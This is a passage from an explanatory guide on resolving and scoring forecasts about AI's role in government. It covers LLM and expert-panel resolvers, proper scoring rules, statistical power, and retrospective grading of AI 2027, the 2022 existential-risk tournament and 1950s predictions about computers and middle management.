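Using several copies of a model protects against errors less than it seems to, because copies tend to make the same mistakes. The three agents disagreed on only 131 questions (8.7 per cent). The two with identical instructions disagreed with each other on 70, and each disagreed with the third, which had different instructions, on at least 100.

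Wen and colleagues gave models a harder set of 259 Polymarket markets that had caused a dispute. The best model, DeepSeek V3.1, agreed with UMA on 232 of them (89.6 per cent), and the worst on 71.4 per cent. The score measures agreement with UMA, not accuracy, so a model would lose a point for correctly answering "no" on the Ukrainian mineral deal. The researchers told the models to use only information from before each ruling, but a model with web access might still have seen the result.

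The models were much worse at predicting from a market's rules whether it would cause a dispute. The best was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from events, such as conflicting reports, rather than from the wording. The evidence is weak, since the models may have missed problems in the wording that a careful lawyer would notice. Still, it suggests that even a well-drafted question needs a plan for disputes.

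### Panels and the grading of Kurzweil

Metaculus can use a *resolution council*, a person or group named in the question's criteria to resolve it, for questions that it thinks could be among the most important 1 per cent on its site. The council chooses the answer that best fits the question, which reduces the risk of an ambiguous resolution. This is the most expensive method because it takes experts' time. A panel of five would need 34 hours in total to read the British transparency records that one person could read in seven.

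The typical problem with a panel is that its members understand the same words differently. The inventor Ray Kurzweil made predictions about 2009 in the 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and several people later graded them. Kurzweil counted 108 predictions and, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, rated 89 as entirely correct and 13 as essentially correct, or 94 per cent in total. Another count found 127 of 147 predictions correct, which is the source of the 86 per cent accuracy that Luu cites in a review of futurists' records.

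In *Assessing Kurzweil: the results*, Armstrong (2013) split the same book into 172 statements and asked volunteers to rate each on a five-point scale from true to false. Nine people made 531 assessments, of which 42 per cent were "true" or "weakly true", 46 per cent were "false" or "weakly false", and the rest were undecided. A second group, from a volunteering site called Youtopia, rated only 30 per cent as "true" or "weakly true".

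| Who graded | Statements in the list | Correct or mostly correct |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, first count | 108 | 94% |
| Kurzweil, second count | 147 | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 | 30% |

The gap between Kurzweil's grades and the volunteers' may come partly from how they divided the text. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be conventional. Armstrong listed this as two predictions, and one grader marked the first false and the second true. Someone who counted it as one prediction might have marked all of it false. But Kurzweil also had a reputation to protect, and nobody should grade their own forecasts if an outsider can.

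The instructions may partly explain the gap between the two groups of volunteers. According to *Assessing Kurzweil: the gory details* (2013), the nine had to assess statements in a random order and judge each one separately from its neighbours. The Youtopia group received neither instruction. A Youtopia volunteer who had just marked one statement about intelligent roads as false might have been harsher on the next.

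Both groups also had to decide for themselves what Kurzweil meant by "many", "most" and "routinely". This is a fair way to find out how readers understand a vague prediction, but graders will then disagree. One reader's first impression of the raw data was that the nine volunteers disagreed with each other more than the Youtopia graders did, but most statements had few graders in common.

A later exercise gives better figures on agreement. In it, 34 volunteers graded 105 of Kurzweil's statements about 2019 on the same scale. The standard deviation of their ratings, a measure of spread, averaged 0.97 points. It would be 0 if everyone agreed, 1.4 if the ratings were spread evenly over the five options, and 2 if half the graders chose "true" and half "false". The graders were unanimous on only five statements, all of which they rated false. They disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7,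 about a claim that computers were everywhere, so that a student without one was "rarely" at a disadvantage. The claim "AI will run most routine governance" contains similarly imprecise words, such as "most" and "routine".

### Choosing a resolver

No method is best for every question about AI in government:

| Resolver | Main cost | Typical error | Most suitable question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform staff | About a quarter of an hour per question | Missing a gap in the criteria until the end | One that a published figure settles |
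| The question's author | Almost nothing | Following the author's own view | Private practice forecasts |
| An exchange | Staff for every market | Grading mistakes, with no outside appeal | One with a named official source |
| Token holders | Bonds, and days of voting if people object | Rulings that favour large holders | One whose answer is obvious to everybody |
| Language models | Computing, plus human spot checks | Giving an answer when data are missing | Large sets of simple questions |
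| Expert panel | Many hours of skilled work | Different readings of the same words | One that depends on how officials work in practice |

A question set can combine these methods. Language models could first try to resolve every question, staff could check the ones that depend on databases or missing figures, and a panel could decide the few that need judgement.

### A procedure for questions that need judgement

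Suppose the question is "Did software decide most routine cases in this government in 2030?" and a panel will answer it in 2031. The procedure below should prevent the worst problems described above.

**The criteria should name the panel before forecasting opens.** Five members are enough, for example two former auditors, an administrative lawyer, a computer scientist and a retired caseworker. The criteria should also name two substitutes, since some members will probably drop out by 2031. Nobody should serve if they work for the government in question, sell it software or have forecast on the question.

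**Agree on written test cases.** The panel answers a list of invented cases and publishes the results with the question. These answers are only an example, and another panel could reasonably choose differently:

| Test case | Did software decide? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A program renews an award under fixed rules and no official sees it | Yes | The question covers all software, not only AI |
| An official approves 5,000 results with one click | Yes | Nobody considered any single case |
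| An AI agent logged in as an official presses "approve" | Yes | The record shows a person's name, but no person acted |
| An official looks at each file for four seconds and changes 2 in 100 | Yes, unless a test with planted errors shows that officials catch most of them | Speed alone doesn't prove that officials defer to the software |
| An official reads each file fully and changes 2 in 100 | No | The official may simply agree with the software |

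If the panel members can't agree on a test case, they have found an unclear term while there is still time to define it. Forecasters can also use the panel's answers on test cases to predict how it will treat real ones.

One person gathers the audits, statistics and agency replies in a single public file, and anyone can add to it for a month. The panel does not vote before a fixed date, such as 30 September 2031, so nobody can push it to decide before the figures are published.

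**Independent voting.** Each member reads the file and sends in a vote of "yes", "no" or "cannot decide", with reasons, before seeing anyone else's. If each of five members has an 80 per cent chance of being right, and their errors are unrelated, the majority will be right about 94 per cent of the time. If they talk first and all follow the most confident member, the chance falls to 80 per cent. People with the same training may make the same mistakes, so the members should come from different professions.

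The panel should publish each member's vote and reasons, including the evidence that mattered most to that member and the test case closest to that evidence. People then have two weeks to object, but only on the grounds that the panel got a fact wrong or ignored one of its own test cases. A reviewer who did not vote, and who was named in advance like the panel, decides whether the panel has to vote again.

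**The question needs a rule for ties.** A five-member panel can still tie if two members vote "yes", two vote "no" and one votes "cannot decide". Three votes for the same answer should settle the question, and otherwise the resolver should annul it. Treating a tie as "no" would favour forecasters who expected little automation. The author can also open a second question about how many of the five members will vote "yes", which would preserve the information in a split vote. A tie would resolve that question to 2.

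## Scoring one question and a set of questions

Once a resolver has declared the answers, calculating the scores takes minutes. It is harder to choose a formula and a standard of comparison, and to avoid overinterpreting a few results.

### Proper scores

A scoring rule is *proper* if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. The Brier score is proper. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* describes a rule that looks sensible but isn't proper, in which forecasters score the probability they gave to whatever happened. The chance that a fair die lands on six is about 17 per cent. A forecaster who reports 17 per cent scores 0.72 on average, but one who reports 5 per cent scores 0.80, so the rule encourages people to exaggerate.

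People often grade public predictions about AI more crudely, by counting hits. The yearly State of AI Report ends with predictions and grades them a year later. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counted 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a success rate of 48 per cent, or 57 per cent with half credit for the partial hits. Without probabilities, nobody can tell whether 48 per cent is good, because it would be excellent for long shots but poor for things that everyone expected.

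### The logarithmic score

Metaculus builds its scores on another proper rule, the *logarithmic score*:

Log score = ln(probability given to what happened)

A perfect forecast scores 0, and worse forecasts get larger negative numbers. The logarithmic score differs from the Brier score mainly in how it treats confident mistakes:

| Probability given to an event that didn't happen | Brier score | Log score |
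|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.81 | −2.3 |
| 99% | 0.980 | −4.6 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | −6.9 |

If an event doesn't happen, having forecast it at 99.9 per cent rather than 99 hardly changes the Brier score, but makes the log score 50 per cent worse. A forecaster who gave zero probability to something that happened would get a log score of minus infinity, so Metaculus accepts only probabilities between 0.1 and 99.9 per cent.

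The logarithmic score suits rare events with serious consequences, which is why Metaculus uses it. If one forecaster gives a 1 in 100 chance that a software fault will stop a million pension payments and another gives 1 in 1,000, their estimates differ by a factor of ten, but their Brier scores will be almost the same. The Brier score is safer for a small set of questions, where one confident miss could dominate the total logarithmic score. Under the logarithmic score, a miss at 99.9 per cent is penalised as much as 31 correct forecasts at 80 per cent combined.

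### A score for numbers

If the question asks what share of decisions software will make, the forecast is a spread of probabilities over all the values from 0 to 100 per cent. One way to score it is to choose several thresholds, such as 25 and 50 per cent, and average the Brier scores. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) does this for every possible threshold, as scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, the documentation of a software library, sets out:

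CRPS = ∫ (F(*x*) − 1[*y* ≤ *x*])² d*x*

Here *y* is the actual result and F(*x*) is the forecaster's probability that the result will be *x* or less. The term 1[*y* ≤ *x*] equals 1 if the result was *x* or less, and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and the score comes in the units of the question. If software turns out to make 44 per cent of decisions, some simple forecasts score as follows:

| Forecast | CRPS, in percentage points |
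|---|---|
| Exactly 45 per cent | 1.0 |
| Anything from 30 to 60 per cent, all equally likely | 2.5 |
| Anything from 0 to 100 per cent, all equally likely | 8.7 |
| Exactly 60 per cent | 16.0 |

The logarithmic score can also be used for forecasts of numbers, but it depends only on the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual result. *Scoring Rules* gives the example of two people who predict the number of goals in a football match and get the same log score because they gave the correct number the same probability. The one who gave more probability to numbers far from the correct one gets a worse CRPS.

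For shares of decisions, the CRPS is usually better because it gives credit for near misses, such as a forecast of 43 per cent when the answer is 44. The logarithmic score is better when extreme values matter most, as with the number of people harmed by a fault. To average a CRPS with Brier scores, the author must put them on the same scale, for example by dividing the CRPS by the width of the range of possible values. The forecast of 30 to 60 per cent would then score 0.025.

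### Skill against a benchmark

Whether a Brier score is good depends on how hard the questions are, so a score of 0.10 is superb for coin tosses but terrible for sunrises. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) shows how mixing easy and hard questions can mislead. In its example, 50 questions are toss-ups and 50 are about events with a 5 per cent chance. One forecaster foresees every rare event but can only guess at the toss-ups. That forecaster gets a worse overall score than another who does somewhat better than chance on the toss-ups and has no special knowledge of the rare events.

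Measuring *skill* against a benchmark makes the difference visible:

Skill = 1 − (forecaster's mean Brier score / benchmark's mean Brier score)

A skill of 100 per cent is perfect, 0 is no better than the benchmark, and a negative figure is worse. With the base rate as the benchmark, the example looks like this:

| Forecaster | Overall Brier score | Skill on rare events | Skill on toss-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
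| Foresees the rare events | 0.125 | 100% | 0% |
| Is better at the toss-ups | 0.099 | 0% | 40% |

The *base rate*, how often similar events have happened before, is a suitable benchmark for questions with many precedents. If there are none, a rough substitute is the share of a forecasting platform's yes-or-no questions that resolve "yes". On Metaculus, this is about 30 per cent, according to Bosse and colleagues. For a figure that agencies publish every year, the trend is a better benchmark, since extending it takes no insight into AI.

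The crowd's forecast is usually the hardest benchmark to beat. Metaculus' Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's log score and everyone else's on the same question, so forecasters aren't penalized for answering hard questions. But a question about Swedish benefit decisions may attract only three people. AI systems could cheaply supply more forecasts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The human forecasts in that comparison date from 2024, so the Institute had to extrapolate. Anyone who uses an AI benchmark should save its forecasts before the question closes.

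Always answering 50 per cent can be a strong benchmark, depending on how the questions are chosen. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) tested AI models on events in simulated worlds. In one set of questions, chosen so that the events' true chances were spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent, a constant forecast of 50 per cent beat every model. The paper measures how far each Brier score exceeds that of someone who knew the true chances. This excess was 0.075 for the constant forecast and averaged 0.141 for the models.

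This is partly because selecting questions in this way makes knowing the base rate less useful. Suppose an event happens 20 per cent of the time, but the author picks cases whose true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. Someone who always says 20 per cent then has an excess of 0.173, while someone who always says 50 per cent has an excess of 0.083. Authors who set thresholds where the answer looks uncertain do something similar, so they should report skill against more than one benchmark.

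### Why one question says little

Suppose an event has a true chance of 70 per cent. One forecaster says 70 per cent and another says 60. If the event happens, the better forecaster scores 0.09 and the other 0.16, a lead of 0.07. If it doesn't, the scores are 0.49 and 0.36, and the better forecaster is behind by 0.13. The average lead per question is

0.7 × 0.07 − 0.3 × 0.13 = 0.01

The gap on any one question is much larger than 0.01 and can favor either forecast. Its standard deviation is 0.20 × √(0.7 × 0.3), or 0.092. Over *n* independent questions, the average gap has a standard error of 0.092/√*n*. A lead of 0.01 equals two standard errors, a common minimum for ruling out luck, when *n* is about 340.

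Even with 340 questions, the better forecaster has only a 50 per cent chance of reaching that minimum, because luck can shrink the lead as easily as widen it. Raising the chance to 80 per cent takes about 680 questions. The worse forecaster wins 30 per cent of the time on a single question and 47 per cent of the time on five such questions, where the better one comes out ahead only if at least four of the five events happen.

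Larger differences in ability are easier to detect, but luck can still outweigh them. Metaculus' *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World* describes a simulation in which one forecaster always knew the true probability and another was off by an average of 6.5 percentage points. The worse forecaster won about 24 per cent of tournaments with 50 questions.

*Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) offers a rule of thumb. If two people's forecasts typically differ by 0.1, their mean Brier scores over 100 questions need to differ by more than 0.02 before luck becomes an implausible explanation. The paper's author had won a tournament by 0.002 and thought the win was probably luck.

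### Questions that share a cause

These calculations assume independent questions, and questions about one government's AI use are not independent. An election, a budget cut or a court ruling could change the answers to all of them at once. If ρ is the average correlation between the score gaps on any two questions, then *n* questions carry as much information as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 340 questions about one government are worth about ten, and no number of extra questions could bring the total above ten. It is therefore better to ask a few questions about each of many governments than hundreds about one.

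### Five questions for the running claim

The set below covers three countries. It starts with a question that is easy to resolve but gives little evidence about the running claim, and ends with one that a panel resolves by judging something very close to that claim.

1. **Will the 2026 US federal AI inventory list at least 1,560 deployed use cases?**  
   Source: the combined file from the Office of Management and Budget, as it stands on 30 September 2027.
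2. **Will British transparency records describe at least ten tools that decide individual cases without an official?**  
   Source: a count by three named readers of the records online on 31 December 2028, published by 31 March 2029.
3. **Will more than 91 per cent of decisions at the 13 Swedish agencies be fully automated in 2030?**  
   Source: the agencies' written replies, received by 30 June 2031.
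4. **Will learned models make at least 10 per cent of those agencies' decisions in 2030 without an official acting on the case?**  
   Source: the same replies, received by 30 June 2031.
5. **Will most of a five-member panel find that AI made most routine decisions in Sweden's government in 2030?**  
   Source: the members' votes, published by 31 December 2031.

The full criteria need rules for edge cases. A model that only flags claims for an official to check doesn't count as making the decision, and the panel counts only learned models as AI. The 91 per cent threshold assumes that the agencies automate half of what was not yet automated in 2019, so the author should raise it if the agencies' 2025 figures already exceed it.

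Suppose a forecaster gives the probabilities in this table, and only the American question resolves "yes":

| Question | Forecast | Answer | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US inventory | 0.80 | Yes | 0.0400 | −0.22 |
| British records | 0.60 | No | 0.3600 | −0.92 |
| Swedish automation | 0.30 | No | 0.0900 | −0.36 |
| Swedish learned models | 0.10 | No | 0.0100 | −0.11 |
| Panel | 0.05 | No | 0.0025 | −0.05 |
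| Mean | | | 0.10 | −0.33 |

The British question accounts for more than 70 per cent of the total Brier score. If the British government abolished the records in 2027 and the resolver annulled the question, the mean would fall from 0.10 to 0.036, even though the forecasts had not improved. The forecaster's skill relative to a constant forecast of 30 per cent would rise from 41 to 81 per cent. Anyone who publishes a score should therefore also publish the number of annulled questions, and compare forecasters only on questions they all answered.

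Five questions are too few to rank two forecasters who nearly agree, but they can be enough when the two strongly disagree. Suppose a believer in the running claim had given probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8. The same answers would give the believer a mean Brier score of 0.52. If the questions were independent, those answers would be about 170 times as likely under the first forecaster's probabilities as under the believer's. If the three Swedish questions always had the same answer, the ratio would be closer to 12, which is still strong evidence against the believer's view.

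### Weights

A simple mean gives the question about the count of American systems the same weight as the question about the panel's verdict. The author could instead weight the questions by, for example, how much each answer should change one's belief in the claim. With weights of 10, 10, 30, 20 and 30 per cent, the forecaster's score would be 0.07 instead of 0.10.

The score stays proper with any weights the author fixes in advance. Metaculus gives less weight to tournament questions that are highly correlated with others, which is a reason to give the three Swedish questions less weight than their importance alone would suggest.

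### Conditional questions

A forecaster may think the answer about learned models depends on the law. Metaculus handles this with a *conditional pair*, in which forecasters give the probability of an event if a condition is met and if it isn't. The condition could be that Sweden's parliament passes a law by the end of 2028 letting learned models refuse benefits without an official. A forecaster might give learned models a 25 per cent chance of reaching the 10 per cent threshold with the law and a 7 per cent chance without it. These two forecasts fit the overall forecast of 10 per cent if the law has a one-in-six chance of passing. Once parliament has passed the law or the deadline has gone by, Metaculus would annul the half of the pair whose condition turned out false and score the other half as usual.

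The difference of 18 percentage points does not measure the effect of the law. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) explains why with the example of face masks. A forecaster who believes that masks save lives might still predict more COVID-19 deaths if the government makes masks compulsory, because governments are most likely to act when deaths are already high. Similarly, the Swedish parliament might pass the law only because agencies had already built the models and were pressing for permission.

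### Early questions and early answers

In the set above, the American question resolves in 2027 and the British one in 2029, so people don't have to wait until 2031 for the first sign of who is right. The results of these *interim questions* give people a reason to revise their forecasts on later questions, and the author can add new interim questions each year.

Questions that can resolve early need careful scoring. "Will any Swedish agency let a learned model refuse benefits on its own before 2031?" could resolve "yes" next year, but it can resolve "no" only at the end. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) shows that some platforms' scores are not proper for such questions, because they weight each person's score by the share of the question's open period in which that person had a forecast. If a 100-day question resolves on day 10, someone who forecast for all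 ten days gets full weight instead of a tenth. Forecasters can therefore expect a better score if they start with a probability that is too high and lower it later. Metaculus avoids this by averaging over the whole planned period and counting the days after an early resolution as zero, but people who were right early can then get small scores.

### When no fact can settle the matter

The panel's verdict is a judgement, so forecasters score well on the fifth question by predicting what experts will think. If one of the five members votes "yes", a forecaster who predicted a 5 per cent share of "yes" votes would score (0.05 − 0.20)², or about 0.02.

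Before relying on agreement, an organiser should consider checking a random sample. Lehmann (2024) points out in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* that a proper score still rewards honesty when there is only some chance it will be applied. If fully investigating every agency costs too much, the organiser could collect forecasts on 50 agencies, then pick five at random and investigate only those.

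If no investigation could answer a question, or the answer would come too late, forecasters can be scored on how well they predict each other's forecasts. Karger and colleagues call their version of this *reciprocal scoring*. Strong forecasters work in separate groups and earn more the closer they come to the other group's median. Forecasters who expect the other group to research the question properly can best predict its median by estimating the true answer.

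Karger and colleagues tested the idea on 1,284 people recruited online, who predicted ten quantities, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, a few weeks ahead. One group competed for prizes for accuracy. Another competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a control group entered a lottery in which accuracy didn't affect the chance of winning. The median errors were −0.53 for the accuracy group, −0.52 for the panel-prediction group and −0.34 for the control group, where lower is better. On a measure that used the whole spread of each forecast, the accuracy group did somewhat better than the panel-prediction group, at −0.61 against −0.51.

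This is encouraging, but everyone in the experiment could look up recent case numbers and oil prices. Two groups predicting whether "AI made most routine decisions" have much less to base their forecasts on, and may converge on whatever newspapers report.

Lehmann, who reviewed more than 25 methods of this kind, concludes that the evidence is too sparse and weak to recommend them yet. Direct scoring is better whenever the truth is available. Many of these methods are so complicated that participants don't understand how to earn the reward. Paying people to match others can also turn forecasting into guessing the majority view. In Lehmann's example, someone recognises an Iberian lynx in a picture but labels it "lynx" because other people probably won't know the species.

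A caseworker who knows that colleagues approve every recommendation unread has the same problem. If the panel is unlikely to find out, the caseworker scores best by predicting the panel's mistake. Karger and colleagues propose solving this with large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10 per cent chance of finding a fact, the chance that they all miss it is 0.5 per cent. A large team is likely to find an obscure article this way, but not something that only a few caseworkers know and none will admit.

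Participants could also coordinate their answers. Three people asked to estimate pandemic deaths over the next century could all write "zero" and collect the prize without doing any work. To discourage this, Karger and colleagues suggest recruiting people with reputations to protect, making them explain their reasoning and hiding who is on which team.

Someone can predict other people's forecasts well and still be wrong about the world. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament on threats to humanity asked participants to predict one another's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the 20 per cent of superforecasters who did this best put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4 per cent, while the 20 per cent who did it worst put it at 7 per cent. Among experts, the figures were 1.1 and 32 per cent. The paper suggests that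 the better predictors plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best. But someone who shares the most common view can predict it without understanding any other view.

### How the AI Futures Project graded AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems learn to do their own research and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. A scenario without probabilities can't receive a Brier score. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) instead estimated that events were moving at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace.

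| Measure | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in late 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | By October 2025 |

The overall figure depends on the weights. Averaging by category gives 58 to 66 per cent, but weighting each prediction equally gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84. The results differ because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The group prefers categories because it considers computing power less informative about the pace of AI progress. That is a reasonable argument, but it would be more convincing if the group had made it before the results were known.

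The grade also depends on what counts as the prediction. The group's published graph of the length of programming tasks that AI could complete contained an error. Progress was at 66 per cent of the pace on the published graph, but 104 per cent of the pace in the model the graph should have shown. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from autumn 2025, had found the scenario only about a month ahead of reality.

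In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. It had dropped older predictions, including the programming test for mid-2025, so the new estimate and the earlier one don't measure the same things. The largest miss was on AI's importance to the public. The survey chosen to measure this showed no progress, although the group thought AI had clearly become more prominent. It wondered whether it had picked the wrong indicator. The group also judged the scenario's account of mid-2026 to be more of a miss, because China's government did not appear to have merged the country's AI projects, but the percentage doesn't include that judgement.

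### How the 2022 tournament turned out

The 2022 tournament did ask for probabilities. It collected forecasts from 169 superforecasters and experts on 172 questions, of which 38 had answers by mid-2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

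| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups made the opposite mistake about climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Mistakes within each subject tended to go in the same direction. A tournament made up only of the AI questions would have made the experts look much better than the superforecasters, but over all 38 questions the difference was not statistically significant.

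Individual participants did much better than members of the public, but they didn't beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The formulas did well because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the median beat the assumption of no change, but not that it beat the trend. The trend will probably be just as hard to beat on the Swedish questions, since agencies replace their computer systems slowly.

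The Institute also found correlations close to zero between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on the risks to humanity by 2100. So the most accurate forecasters so far don't share a view of the distant future that others could adopt. Short-term accuracy may still be useful for judging long-term forecasts, because nobody yet knows which long-term views are right. The next group of questions resolves in 2030.

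## Grading earlier predictions that machines would manage organisations

Companies began buying computers in the 1950s, and researchers soon predicted that the machines would change who managed those companies. The deadlines for these forecasts passed decades ago. In 2015 the World Economic Forum asked executives and experts about similar changes, using dates and percentages. Even with this more precise wording, the item about AI directors is still hard to grade.

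### Management in the 1980s

In 1958 the American business school researchers Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler published "Management in the 1980's". Pinsonneault and Kraemer (1993), in *The Impact of Information Technology on Middle Managers*, list it among several works that predicted fewer middle managers. The reasoning was that middle managers mostly carried information between the top of a company and its operations, and that computers would take over this work. Top managers would take back decisions they had delegated. Most of the remaining middle managers would have more routine jobs, a few would join top management, and the organisation would be shaped like an hourglass.

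This is three predictions, about how many middle managers there are, what their jobs involve and where decisions are made. Each needs its own grade, because a company could centralise its decisions without dismissing anyone.

In a 1960 essay, the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that by 1985 it would be technically possible for machines to manage corporations, but he did not predict that they would. He expected people in 1985 to have roughly the same range of jobs as in 1960, because companies would go on employing people for whatever people did relatively best.

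The prediction about ability failed on any ordinary test, since no computer in 1985 could negotiate with a supplier or interview a job applicant. But an unused ability can't be observed, so a defender could argue that companies had the technology and chose not to build the system. A question about ability therefore needs a demonstration, such as a program that runs a factory's purchasing for a year without anyone changing an order. The prediction about jobs was largely right, so quoting only the prediction about ability makes Simon look much more wrong than he was.

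Leavitt, one of the forecasters, made an early assessment with Klahr in about 1966, in *Tasks, Organization Structures, and Computer Programs*. They reported that computers had replaced many routine jobs at lower levels and had hardly affected top managers, while middle line managers "have not been swept away". Companies were centralising information, but it was less clear that they were centralising decisions. Some used the centralised information to make decisions at the top, while others let staff at every level use it to make the decisions they had made before.

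Leavitt could have replied that the deadline was still many years away. The paper mentions this defence, that "1966 is not 1986", but sets it aside. The defence is valid, but it left readers with nothing to check for two decades. Klahr and Leavitt expected a new spurt of computerisation soon and another a few years later. They also noted that their general predictions resembled those of Simon and Allen Newell, who had written eight years earlier that computers were about to reach "the very core of managerial activity". An interim question helps when the predicted change is always a few years off. For example, Leavitt and Whisler could have predicted how many managers ten named companies would employ in 1965.

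### Fewer middle managers, or more?

By 1993 researchers had published enough studies for a proper grading, and Pinsonneault and Kraemer found that they contradicted each other. Seven supported the view that information technology reduces the number of middle managers, and nine supported the opposite. Many of these studies measured something related, such as where decisions were made. Among those that looked directly at the number of managers or the levels of management, there were four on each side. These are six of the eight:

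| Organisations studied | Published | Result after computerisation |
|---|---|---|
| 19 insurance companies | 1970 | Fewer levels of management |
| Two merged divisions that handled pay and benefits | 1986 | Fewer line managers, more specialists higher up, same total staff |
| US industries from 1975 to 1985 | 1988 | Fewer managers where investment in technology rose |
| A shoe manufacturer | 1964 | 17 per cent fewer clerical staff, over 22 per cent more managerial staff |
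| 254 city, county and state governments | 1968 | More levels, especially in the middle |
| 110 manufacturers in New Jersey | 1976 | More levels and more managers |

Only one of the seven studies on the "fewer" side defined "middle management", and the missing definitions could change the result. Suppose a company dismisses 100 heads of regional offices and hires 120 analysts with "manager" in their job title. It has 100 fewer managers if the word means people who supervise others, and 20 more if it means people with the title. The merged divisions in the table went through a similar change.

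Whisler, one of the forecasters, also carried out the study of insurance companies, which provided some of the evidence for the forecast. This doesn't prove bias, but a count by someone else would have been more convincing.

Pinsonneault and Kraemer explain the contradiction by who controls the computers. Top managers tend to use the technology to cut middle managers where they control both the computing and the company's other decisions, but where both kinds of decision are decentralised, middle managers use it to add to their own numbers. The support is thin because the theory was fitted to existing studies and the only new evidence is one case study. If the theory is right, the original forecast left out a condition and would have been better as a *conditional pair*, with one forecast for centralised companies and another for decentralised ones.

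### Drucker's verdict

In *From Middle Management to Knowledge Organization*, the management writer Peter Drucker recalls that experts in the 1950s predicted that middle management would disappear by 1980 and that the computer or top management would make all the decisions. He writes that "very few predictions have been disproven so fast and so completely," because a boom in middle management began at once and lasted twenty years.

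The verdict is fair for the prediction that Drucker describes, because even a modest number of middle managers still at work in 1980 would refute the extreme claim that they would disappear. Leavitt and Whisler had made a milder prediction, that middle management would shrink and lose status, and a boom in the 1950s and 1960s is weak evidence about the 1980s.

Later employment figures also favour Drucker's side. The management writers Gary Hamel and Michele Zanini found that the number of managers, supervisors and support staff in the United States almost doubled between 1983 and 2014, while employment in other occupations grew by less than 40 per cent. But this group includes people above and below middle management, so the middle could have shrunk while the total grew. The figures also can't show how many managers companies would have employed without computers.

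Pinsonneault and Kraemer cite a 1988 article by Drucker for a similar, later prediction that the American middle management workforce would shrink by over 60 per cent in the next decade. Unlike Leavitt and Whisler's forecast, this one included a figure for the decline. It was very probably wrong, given the growth in managers overall. But a defender could again exploit the lack of a definition of "middle management", especially since, according to another 1988 estimate, technology had already eliminated almost a third of these jobs, or about two million.

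Under the rules for resolving questions, the claim that middle management would disappear by 1980 resolves as "no". A resolver should annul the claim that there would be fewer middle managers in the 1980s, because the answer depends on a definition that Leavitt and Whisler never gave. Annulling it is lenient, but marking it wrong would mean choosing the definition for them after seeing the data.

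### The 2015 survey

The World Economic Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015) used much more specific wording. In March 2015 the Forum asked people in information and communications technology when each of 21 "tipping points" would occur, and received 816 responses. Respondents could choose from options ranging from "it has already happened" to more than 20 years, or answer "never". The Forum published the share who answered ten years or less under the heading of tipping points expected "by 2025".

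Three of the 21 items are about machines taking over institutional work. The table treats the share of respondents as if it were a probability, and gives the Brier score for each possible answer:

| Item | Expected it by 2025 | Brier score if yes | Brier score if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first AI machine on a corporate board of directors | 45.2% | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 30 per cent of corporate audits performed by AI | 75.4% | 0.06 | 0.57 |
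| The first government to replace its census with big-data sources | 82.9% | 0.03 | 0.69 |

If a grader always picks the more flattering answer, the mean score is 0.10, which would be very good. Always picking the less flattering answer gives 0.52, about twice as bad as assigning 50 per cent to every item. The wording of each item supports either answer, so the mean could fall anywhere in this range.

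**Audits.** Suppose an accounting firm audits 100 companies. Software checks every transaction in 90 of the audits and does a fifth of the firm's total work, and a human auditor signs all 100 opinions. The share of audits "performed by AI" is then 90 per cent if AI only has to take some part in the audit, 20 per cent if the measure is the share of work done, and 0 per cent if AI must do the audit with no human auditor responsible for it. The last reading is the natural one, and on it the answer is no, because auditors still have to sign audit opinions. On the first reading the answer could well be yes, but the Forum named no source that counts such audits.

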